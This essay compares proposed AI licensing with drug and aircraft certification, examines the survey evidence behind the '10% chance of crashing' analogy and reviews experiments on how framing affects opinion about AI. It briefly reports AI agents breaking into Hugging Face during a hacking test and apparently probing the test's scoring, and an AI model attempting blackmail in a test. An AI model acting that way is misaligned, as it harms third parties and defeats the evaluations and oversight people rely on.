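In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a drug for strep throat after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI models, begins with this disaster because it led Congress to make drug companies submit evidence of safety. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly outside the United States, a 1962 law required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to show that a drug worked.

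A company now tests a drug's dose and toxicity in the laboratory, then needs the FDA's permission before it gives the drug to the first volunteer. Trials on people run in several phases and can involve thousands of patients. FDA experts take six to ten months to review the results.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new type of aircraft. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on tests that would show the design meets each requirement, and the manufacturer carries them out on the ground and in the air. One requirement is that a failure which would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the parts. If any one of three independent hydraulic systems is enough to steer the aircraft, and each fails once in a thousand hours, the chance of losing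 all three in the same hour is

$$10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\times10^{-3}=10^{-9}.$$

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. In 1989 fragments of a burst engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10 at once.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It looks for the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules.

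Aviation has a separate system for reporting near misses because of a crash in December 1974. The crew of a TWA jet approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers and removed their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an honest mistake if the pilot reports it within ten days.

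### A plane with a 10% chance of crashing

The best-known aviation analogy in the AI debate concerns the odds of a crash rather than the certification process. In the *New York Times* essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) ask readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone. They write that in a 2022 survey of over 700 academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similar from future AI. A television interviewer answered "Leave me at the gate!" when Raskin described the same scenario, according to the forum post *Video Link*.

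The numbers come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. People can publish at these conferences without having built any company's model, so "the engineers who built it" is a loose description.

AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in several ways, and few people received every version. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the number who answered each version, along with results from a larger survey in 2023.

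| Survey | What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | not given |
| 2022 | The same, through human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | at least half |
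| 2023 | AI advances causing extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The essay's "half" matches the third row, which has 162 answers, not 700. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers assigned the questions at random, so these 162 people did not choose to answer a question that others skipped. A random sample of that size puts the share within about eight percentage points, and the first row, from a much larger group, is also close to half. The 83% who never replied are a bigger worry than the sample size. But in 2023 the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social impact of very advanced machines, which suggests that the result did not come from a few worried enthusiasts.

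The essay's sentence about half the experts has better support now than when the essay appeared. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least a 10% chance. Researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that one such researcher, Anthropic's Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He fits the essay's description of a worried engineer better than most of the survey's respondents.

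### What the comparison loses

An engineer's failure rate applies to repeated events. American airlines operate over ten million flights a year, so if each had a 10% chance of crashing, there would be more than a million crashes a year. A single day of flights would show that the estimate was wrong. The AI researchers' figure is about a single future, involving systems that nobody had built when they answered, so past cases can't confirm or correct it.

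The survey answers are also inconsistent in a way that failure rates cannot be. A plane cannot be more likely to crash from engine failure than to crash from any cause, but the median estimate was 10% for extinction through loss of control and only 5% for extinction from AI advances of any kind. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that a more specific scenario might seem more likely. The same gap appeared in the much larger survey a year later, which makes chance a weaker explanation.

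A single figure also hides disagreement among respondents. On the general question in 2022, a quarter of them put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 0%. If every engineer found the same fault and put the danger at 10%, the airline would fix it. If half said 0% and half said 20%, the average would still be 10%, but the airline would first need to find out what they disagreed about. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting put it at 0.38%.

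Giansiracusa (2023) made the main objection the day after the essay appeared. He wrote that flight safety relies on well-understood physics and data, whereas the estimates about AI are "just made-up numbers". He added that airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is dangerous, but AI experts may benefit if people think their technology is immensely powerful. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also object to how the survey's questions frame the subject.

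AI Impacts defends the answers as evidence against the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried, without claiming that they are reliable forecasts. It also points out that governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

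Hinton's admission weakens the plane analogy as an estimate of risk but strengthens it as an argument about the burden of proof. An engineer who said that nobody could estimate the chance of a crash would not reassure passengers, and the FAA would refuse to certify the aircraft, since the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. Whether AI developers should carry the same burden is a separate question, because refusing permission would deprive people of the technology's benefits if it turned out to be safe. The essay's analogy omits that loss, since a passenger who doesn't board misses only a trip.

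IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* also mixes opinion with engineering standards. It describes a June 2026 study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and notes that this level would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks. But these percentages were also judgements, and the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is very different from a crash that kills everyone on board.

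### What would a certificate for an AI model cover?

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on the FAA's procedure. A company would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The company would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and issue a card stating how the company may use the model. *Certified Safe* argues that this suits AI because few companies can afford such training and most of them develop models in similar stages.

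It also lists the obstacles, and the hardest are a complete list of requirements and experiments that reliably show a model meets them. An aircraft has one purpose, so engineers can write down most of what it must do, including landing in a crosswind and flying with one engine out. A drug trial tests a stated use in a stated group of patients. If 3,000 patients take the drug without a particular side effect, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one patient in 1,000 will suffer it, since

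$$(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.05 .$$

This assumes that later patients resemble the ones in the trial. Suppose an AI model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, but only 80% of its real work resembles the tests. If it fails 5% of the time on the rest, its overall failure rate may be as high as

$$0.8\times0.001+0.2\times0.05\approx 1.1\%,$$

more than ten times what the tests suggested. Because a model's skills are uneven, passing tests on contracts says little about how it will handle a medical question. Redundancy helps less as well. Three copies of the same model checking one another are not like three independent hydraulic systems, because they are likely to share the same blind spots.

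American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA never reviewed. But a doctor normally makes that decision, whereas a user can put an AI model to a new use by typing a different request.

The Rockefeller Foundation contrasts "an FDA for AI", which suggests that the government inspects and approves applications, with "an MPAA for AI", which suggests self-regulation like that of the film industry's association. It objects that both analogies treat AI as a distinct industry or set of products, when it is a general-purpose technology. This objection hardly applies to a program that reads chest X-rays, which has a stated use and can go through something close to a drug trial. It is strongest against a single certificate for a general model, so regulators could borrow drug approval for particular applications and still lack a good way to approve the models those applications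 run on.

### Learning from crashes

Supporters of the aviation comparison can reply that aircraft also flew before anyone fully understood their hazards. In 1952, the British Comet became the first jet airliner to enter service. Early in 1954, two Comets broke up in flight within three months. Investigators put a complete aircraft in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The manufacturer had tested part of a cabin for far longer, but only after exposing it to a much higher pressure, which probably strengthened the metal where cracks would otherwise have started.

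The investigators had therefore found a danger that the approval tests missed, and later designers could guard against it. Much of what the FAA now requires has a similar history. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, although a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. On this view, useful AI rules do not require a complete theory first, and rulemaking should start with investigation and reporting.

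This is a good reply to anyone who thinks regulation must wait for a science of AI. But like the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, it works only if people survive the worst accident, and in the *New York Times* essay's analogy everyone is on the plane. Lessons may also become outdated sooner in AI. Metal fatigue threatens every pressurised cabin, but a fault in one AI model may disappear from the next while a new fault appears.

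Confidential reporting would also need some redesign. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among many thousands of others, but only a few companies build frontier models. A reader might therefore recognise the company, and perhaps the team, from the incident alone.

### The borrowed parts in 2026

In August 2026, an AI incident received something like an air accident investigation. The previous month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI published a report, as did two outside research groups, METR and Redwood. METR's was titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The reports appeared about six weeks after the attack, whereas a full air accident report often takes a year or more. But unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, METR has no legal power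 to demand records, so such an investigation depends on the company's cooperation.

The incident also shows a limit of approval at the point of sale, because the harm happened during testing. Drug and aviation regulators control trials and test flights too, and *Certified Safe* would require permission before training. Testing AI agents also poses a problem that testing aircraft and drugs does not. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

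OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, and proposed safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It puts the burden of proof on the developer without requiring the regulator to write a complete list of tests first, which suits a technology that changes quickly. However, the developer chooses the argument, so how strict the method is depends on the people who can reject it.

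Illinois has an AI audit law. Auditors generally check whether a company has done what the rules or its own policies require. That is useful when a company has promised precautions that outsiders cannot see, but a developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model if the procedures are poor. Unlike FAA approval, an audit does not by itself give anyone the power to keep a product off the market.

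### Asking the public about an FDA for AI

Americans have seemed to like the idea of an FDA for AI. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults online whether a federal agency should regulate AI, similarly to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 70% of US adults would say yes and 21% no, with 9% unsure.

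Monmouth University had asked about 805 people almost the same question in January, about having "a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence" the way the FDA regulates approvals. Only 55% were in favour and 41% were against. The 15-point gap in support between the two polls is too large to be chance alone, though they differed in how they found people and when they asked. Monmouth had also described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which might have been expected to raise support for regulation.

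Neither question explained what approval would involve, such as how long a company would have to wait or who would pay. Respondents could have said yes because they wanted tests before release or because they trusted the FDA. Neither poll asked a random half of its respondents a version of the question that left out the FDA, so the results cannot show whether the comparison itself increased support.

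## Do comparisons change what people think about AI risk and policy?

Testing whether a comparison such as "an FDA for AI" changes people's minds requires an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, any difference in their answers larger than chance would explain must come from the texts. Psychologists had used this method to study metaphors for social problems for years before anyone applied it to AI.

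### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known of these experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real wild beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then cage or kill it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for example with a vaccine or a hygiene campaign. If metaphors guide reasoning, people should favor policing when crime is described as a beast and social reform when it is described as a virus.

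The researchers then gave people a short report on crime in the invented city of Addison. One version opened by calling crime a wild beast preying on the city, and the other called it a virus infecting the city. People favoured law enforcement overall, but more strongly after reading about the beast. The effect appeared again when the two versions differed by a single word.

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two researchers let people choose from a list of solutions, and the metaphor still affected their choices. Very few participants thought it had played an important part in their decision, so people who say a comparison did not sway them may be wrong.

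*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) describes experiments in which other researchers added a version of the report with no metaphor. Without that version, a gap between the two groups could mean that "beast" made people harsher, that "virus" made them milder, or both. The researchers also tried removing the report's other imagery, such as the statements that Addison's "defense systems have weakened" and that the city had "succumbed". Reading about crime increased support for enforcement, but whether the report mentioned a beast, a virus or neither made no detectable difference.

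Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied with new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, but that the metaphors still influenced people's views. Such a shift could hide a small effect, because a policy that once appealed mainly to people who thought of crime as a beast may later appeal to almost everyone. The crime experiments suggest that one word can sometimes change which policy people prefer, but that the effect can disappear when the text or the public mood changes.

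A single word also adds very little metaphor to a text. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, a meta-analysis by Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), distinguishes frames that change individual words from frames that change the underlying concept. For example, saying that crime "infects" a city changes a word, while describing the whole problem in terms of carriers, outbreaks and immunity changes the concept. Brugman and colleagues point out that earlier overviews mostly covered frames that change individual words.

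*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 works and compared studies that analyse political language with studies that measure how people respond to it. The metaphors in the first group were typically more negative and more extreme, and more often came from real politics. Experiments may therefore miss the effect of the harshest metaphors. Analysing speeches alone can't show that a metaphor had any effect, because there is no control group.

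### Calling it AI, automation or robotics

The simplest way to vary how AI is described is to change its name. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in a survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019 by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They asked which of ten applications use "artificial intelligence", but replaced that term with "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" for a randomly chosen three-quarters of respondents. The table gives some of the results from GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*.

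| Application | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |

The term made a clear difference for nine of the ten applications, all except social robots. Fewer than a third of the people who saw "AI" thought that Google Translate used it, although it already ran on neural networks. So many people who gave an opinion of AI must have been thinking more of robots and driverless cars than of the software they used every day.

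The name had much less effect on what people wanted done. Zhang and Dafoe also asked whether AI, robots, or AI and robots together "require careful management". Agreement was 84% for AI and 82% for each of the other two. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports that differences this small could easily arise by chance. But the question was a poor test of framing, because hardly anyone objects to careful management in the abstract. A question about banning a product or spending public money would have left more room for the wording to affect answers.

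Opinion changed more when people were asked about a different technology. Zhang and Dafoe asked people about developing AI and about developing high-level machine intelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), average support fell from 0.25 to 0.01. This was not a randomised comparison, because everyone answered both questions, but the difference between the two technologies can explain the drop without a framing effect.

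### Pandora's box and the arms race

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in a nationally representative American survey. Some people saw AI framed as a source of social progress, and others saw it framed as a Pandora's box, the container in Greek myth that releases every evil into the world when opened. When asked about developing, funding and banning AI, people who saw the "social progress" frame were more supportive of the technology.

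Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures, showing virtual assistants, personal robots, menacing AIs from films, or no picture. The pictures had no overall effect, but they did change how well the text frames worked. As a hypothetical example, if a menacing robot raised support by five points beside the hopeful text and lowered it by five points beside the gloomy one, its average effect would be zero, but it would widen the gap between the texts by ten points. A film still in an article on AI may therefore change how readers respond to the text, even if it has no effect on average.

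The Pandora's box frame conveys a general sense of threat, and it also implies that some mistakes with AI would be permanent, because in the myth nobody can put the evils back. Readers might respond to the threat or to the claim about permanence, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

Zhang and Dafoe tested how rhetoric about an AI arms race affects policy preferences. They assigned people to read a nationalist text, a text on the risks of an arms race, a text about common humanity, or no text. Everyone then rated two statements, one that the United States should invest more in military AI and one that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race. The text on the risks of an arms race reduced support for military investment, but the texts otherwise did little to change people's preferences.

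The relationship between the two answers may be more interesting than the effects. People who think in terms of an arms race often treat arming and cooperating as alternatives, so anyone who favoured one should have opposed the other. Yet the correlation was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that the two answers always moved in opposite directions and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Even among people who had read about the risks it was −0.12. Squaring that figure gives

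$$(-0.12)^2 \approx 0.014,$$

so one answer accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in the other. Much of the public apparently saw no conflict between building military AI and negotiating about it, which was also how the superpowers behaved for much of the Cold War.

### Good and bad news about energy

Comparisons often give people new information, which can change their opinions substantially. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental costs, or no text. They also varied whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The table shows how much each text changed the average answer relative to the group that read no text.

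| Question | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Plans to use AI in future | −0.6 | −9.3 |

The first two scales run from −100 to 100. People who read nothing averaged 8.5 on the environment, which is close to neutral. The positive text made readers fairly optimistic, and the negative one made them pessimistic. Support for stricter rules began at 42 and stayed well above zero in every group. The texts moved support for regulation by only about two points for every ten they moved beliefs about the environment, and the drop in support after the positive text was small enough that it could be due to chance. Someone can change their mind about AI's electricity use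 and still want regulation for other reasons.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the positive and negative texts differed in more than tone. The positive text concentrated on saving energy in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. This probably explains why the positive text had such a large effect on subsidies for heating and cooling, and why only the negative text affected views of AI's impact on humanity. The difference between +15.4 and −6.3 therefore doesn't show that good news about AI is more persuasive than bad news.

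Some people still drew broad conclusions from the positive text. Willingness to pay for a chatbot was 8 points higher among those who had read about efficient buildings, although a better thermostat is no evidence that a chatbot is worth paying for or good for the environment. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people treat different technologies as one category because they share the label "AI". This is also an analogy, from one AI product to another, and people seem to make it without being asked to.

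People's answers were much the same whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the good news. Only their preference for AI-enabled fridges differed clearly, and with so many outcomes measured, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

### The metaphors people choose for themselves

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" instead of giving them a frame to read, as the studies above did. They recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 and obtained 11,790 usable metaphors. A program grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers combined the groups into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god.

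They also measured how far each metaphor treated AI as a person. A language model estimated how likely the words "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI", compared with "it":

$$A = \log\frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}.$$

On the measure of human-likeness, "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "she is a teacher" sounds much more natural than "it is a teacher", while "AI is a library" would score below zero. Over the period, this measure rose by 34% and a similar measure of warmth rose by 41%.

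The metaphors people chose, together with the measures of human-likeness, warmth and competence, accounted for 21% of the variation in trust in AI and 18% of the variation in willingness to adopt it. "God", "brain" and "thief" were among the best predictors, and people who chose "thief" trusted AI less.

It is tempting to conclude that a company could win trust by persuading people to think of AI as a brain or a friend. But nobody assigned these metaphors at random. Someone who already distrusts AI, perhaps because it copied their drawings, has a reason to call it a thief. A third factor could also produce both the metaphor and the trust. Imagine 600 regular users of AI and 400 people who never use it, with these habits:

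| Group | Choose a humanlike metaphor | Trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| 600 regular users | 60% | 70% |
| 400 non-users | 20% | 30% |

Suppose that within each group the choice of metaphor has nothing to do with trust. There are then 360 users and 80 non-users with a humanlike metaphor, and the share of them who trust AI is

$$\frac{0.7\times360 + 0.3\times80}{440} \approx 63\%.$$

Among the other 560 people, the share is 47%. The humanlike metaphor seems to be associated with trust that is 16 percentage points higher, although it has no effect on anyone.

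Differences between groups also make it hard to infer how metaphors affect trust. Cheng and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to describe AI in human terms, yet women tend to trust it less. If humanlike metaphors do increase trust, some other factor must more than offset that effect among women. People's metaphors are good evidence of how they see AI, but testing whether wording changes that view requires randomly assigning people to different wordings.

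### "The model thinks" and an alarming text

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in humanlike terms changes how people see it. Critics have long complained that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead people about what AI can do. The researchers took three published articles about LLMs and three about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They edited each set into a humanlike version and a plain version with the same substance. For example, "how they think and make the decisions they do" became "the mechanisms behind them".

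The analysis included the 815 of 900 participants who passed a reading test. Before and after reading seven or eight pages, they answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, replacement of human workers, safety testing and AI's overall impact on society. About a hundred participants read alarming articles instead, so that the researchers could check whether one reading session could change anyone's mind.

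To measure the effect of the humanlike wording, the researchers subtracted the change among people who read the plain version from the change among those who read the humanlike one, averaging over the two technologies. For AI's overall impact, on a five-point scale, this gives

$$\frac{0.13+0.10}{2}-\frac{0.13+0.05}{2}\approx 0.03 ,$$

which is next to nothing.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to tell whether a small difference meant that the wording had no effect or that the experiment was too crude to detect one. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results would be if the wording had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none. They counted a factor above 3 in favor of either possibility as moderate evidence, and anything weaker as inconclusive.

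For AI's overall impact, the Bayes factor was 8.2 in favour of no effect. Someone who first thought an effect and no effect equally likely should now be about 89% confident that there is none ($8.2/9.2 \approx 0.89$). With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, and the other, on whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

That confidence depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. They assumed that a typical effect would be about half a point out of four, and on that basis 7 of the 13 measures for the LLM articles favoured no effect. When Hou and colleagues halved the expected size as a check, only 2 of the 13 did, and the rest were inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence against a sizeable immediate effect of humanlike wording, but not against a small one. Hou and colleagues point out that a small effect could still matter if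 millions of people meet such wording every day.

After reading the alarming articles, people viewed AI's impact on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factors in favour of these changes were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. The table gives the average change on three of the five-point scales.

| Outcome | Humanlike wording | Plain wording | Alarming articles |
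|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is positive | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing can prevent harm | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.32 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.14 |

In the last row, agreement with the claims about losing control fell after every text, even the alarming one, probably because the later claims were harder to accept rather than because the texts reassured people. The questions before the reading included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while those after it included the stronger claim that people may no longer be able to turn AI off. It is fairer to compare the groups with each other, because everyone answered the same questions. People who read the alarming articles ended up about 0.4 points more worried about control than those who read the neutral ones.

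Hou and colleagues tested the alarming articles only by comparing the same people's answers before and after reading them, and the result on loss of control was inconclusive. The safety-testing questions also changed, and confidence rose among everyone else, so the fall of 0.32 probably understates the effect. The question about society stayed the same, so the drop there is easy to interpret.

The alarming articles had no clear effect on whether people thought AI would replace human workers, but they did make people describe a chatbot in more humanlike terms. This suggests that worry about AI can lead to humanlike language as well as result from it, which is another reason to be cautious about Cheng's survey.

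### When a few words carry a lot of content

These experiments suggest that wording affects opinion much less than content does. Replacing "AI" with "robots" left support for careful management almost unchanged, and replacing "thinks" with "processes" had little or no effect on anything Hou and colleagues measured. New claims about AI's energy use or its dangers changed opinion quickly. Two earlier experiments that Hou and colleagues cite, one on humanlike language and one on calling a car's AI "trustworthy" or "reliable", also found that wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products.

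The crime experiments do not fit this pattern neatly, because a single word, "beast" or "virus", sometimes changed which policies people preferred. This is likely because people already know what to do about a beast or a virus, and the responses differ, so the word alone can suggest a policy. "The model thinks" does not suggest any policy that "the model processes" does not.

If this is right, the effect of a technological comparison should depend heavily on what the reader already knows about the technology. To someone who knows about the Baruch Plan and the inspection of nuclear sites, "AI is like nuclear technology" suggests treaties, inspectors and control of materials. Someone who knows only about Hiroshima may conclude just that AI is terribly dangerous. Similarly, a person who has never heard of David's work on factories is unlikely to associate "AI is the new electricity" with a forty-year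 delay, and more likely to think of something useful that comes from a wall socket. A writer who wants readers to draw a particular lesson from a comparison should therefore state that lesson explicitly.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a forum post about a test of short stories, suggests that stories raise more concern when readers can easily imagine the danger, particularly if the story puts a human face on it, and recommends analogies for that purpose. But vivid stories usually contain more detail than dull ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of picturing a risk from the effect of learning more about it.

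### An experiment on nuclear power, electricity and aircraft

The alarming articles in Hou's experiment include a nuclear comparison. One tells how a Soviet officer prevented the use of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and says that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Another quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work on the atomic bomb. But the articles also describe a chatbot that posted offensive messages, a game-playing AI that betrayed its allies, Geoffrey Hinton's regrets about his life's work and an AI model that tried to blackmail an executive in a test. Any of these could have changed people's minds, so we can't tell from the results what the nuclear comparison contributed.

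None of these experiments randomly assigned people to compare AI with nuclear weapons, electricity or aircraft while keeping everything else the same. Somebody may have run such a test elsewhere, and it would not be hard to design. Everyone could read the same paragraph about what AI systems can do, followed by one of these endings:

| Group | Ending |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | "Governments have faced a choice like this before, with nuclear technology" |
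| 3 | "Governments have faced a choice like this before, with electricity" |
| 4 | A plain statement that some technologies can kill millions of people and need international inspection |

Comparing Groups 1 and 2 would show whether the nuclear comparison has an effect. Group 4 receives the claims that the comparison is likely to suggest, without the word "nuclear". If Groups 2 and 4 gave the same answers, the comparison would probably be shorthand for those claims. If Group 2 were much more alarmed than Group 4, the word itself would be adding something, such as dread. The questions should cover dates and usefulness as well as danger, because a comparison with electricity might make people expect slower effects without changing how afraid they are.

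The experiment would need plenty of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two groups, when about half of people support a policy and the researchers accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{d^2}.$$

An experiment needs about 175 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 15 percentage points, as large as the gap between the two polls on an FDA for AI, and nearly 1,600 in each group to detect a difference of five points. Comparisons could therefore have a modest effect even if a small experiment found none.

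People also hear comparisons in circumstances that a survey leaves out. In Hou's experiment, participants read alone and answered immediately, with nobody to disagree with them. In politics, someone who compares AI with the atomic bomb will usually face an opponent who compares it with electricity. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how researchers followed a survey experiment with six online discussions of six people each. They introduced the frames that had worked well in the experiment to see how people used them in argument. Thirty-six people are too few to measure an effect on opinion, but such discussions can show whether people repeat a comparison, adapt it or laugh at it.

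### Would officials respond in the same way?

Nearly all the evidence comes from the American public, and Hou and colleagues studied only people without a background in computer science. Comparisons could have a stronger or weaker effect on the people who write AI policy. Officials often know more about the subject, have staff to check claims and must defend their decisions, which should make a passing metaphor less persuasive. But they also hear the same comparisons repeatedly from lobbyists and colleagues, and have little time to examine each one. Hou and colleagues did not test the effect of repetition.

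*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports an experiment that gave AI researchers and members of the public the same scenario. They were asked to imagine that they worked at a technology company ten years in the future and had come to believe that its most advanced AI model had subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the model. Of the 178 AI researchers who read a basic version, 54% supported the project and 20% opposed it. Of another 179 who read a version in which there were no safeguards, 22% supported it and 56% opposed it.

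So experts still respond to what a scenario contains, as they should, since a lack of safeguards is a good reason to oppose a project. The experiment does not show whether they would also respond to a mere change of wording. The participants were also AI researchers, not officials, and in opposing an imaginary project they faced none of the accountability a minister would face for blocking a real one.

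Testing officials directly would be difficult because there are so few of them. With 100 in each of two groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, by the formula above, and most of the wording effects in these experiments were probably much smaller. Historical cases such as those in Maas's review show officials and courts using comparisons, but a minister may call AI "nuclear" because they already want a treaty. Asking the minister would not settle whether the comparison had influenced them, since hardly anyone in the crime experiments thought that the metaphor had affected their views.
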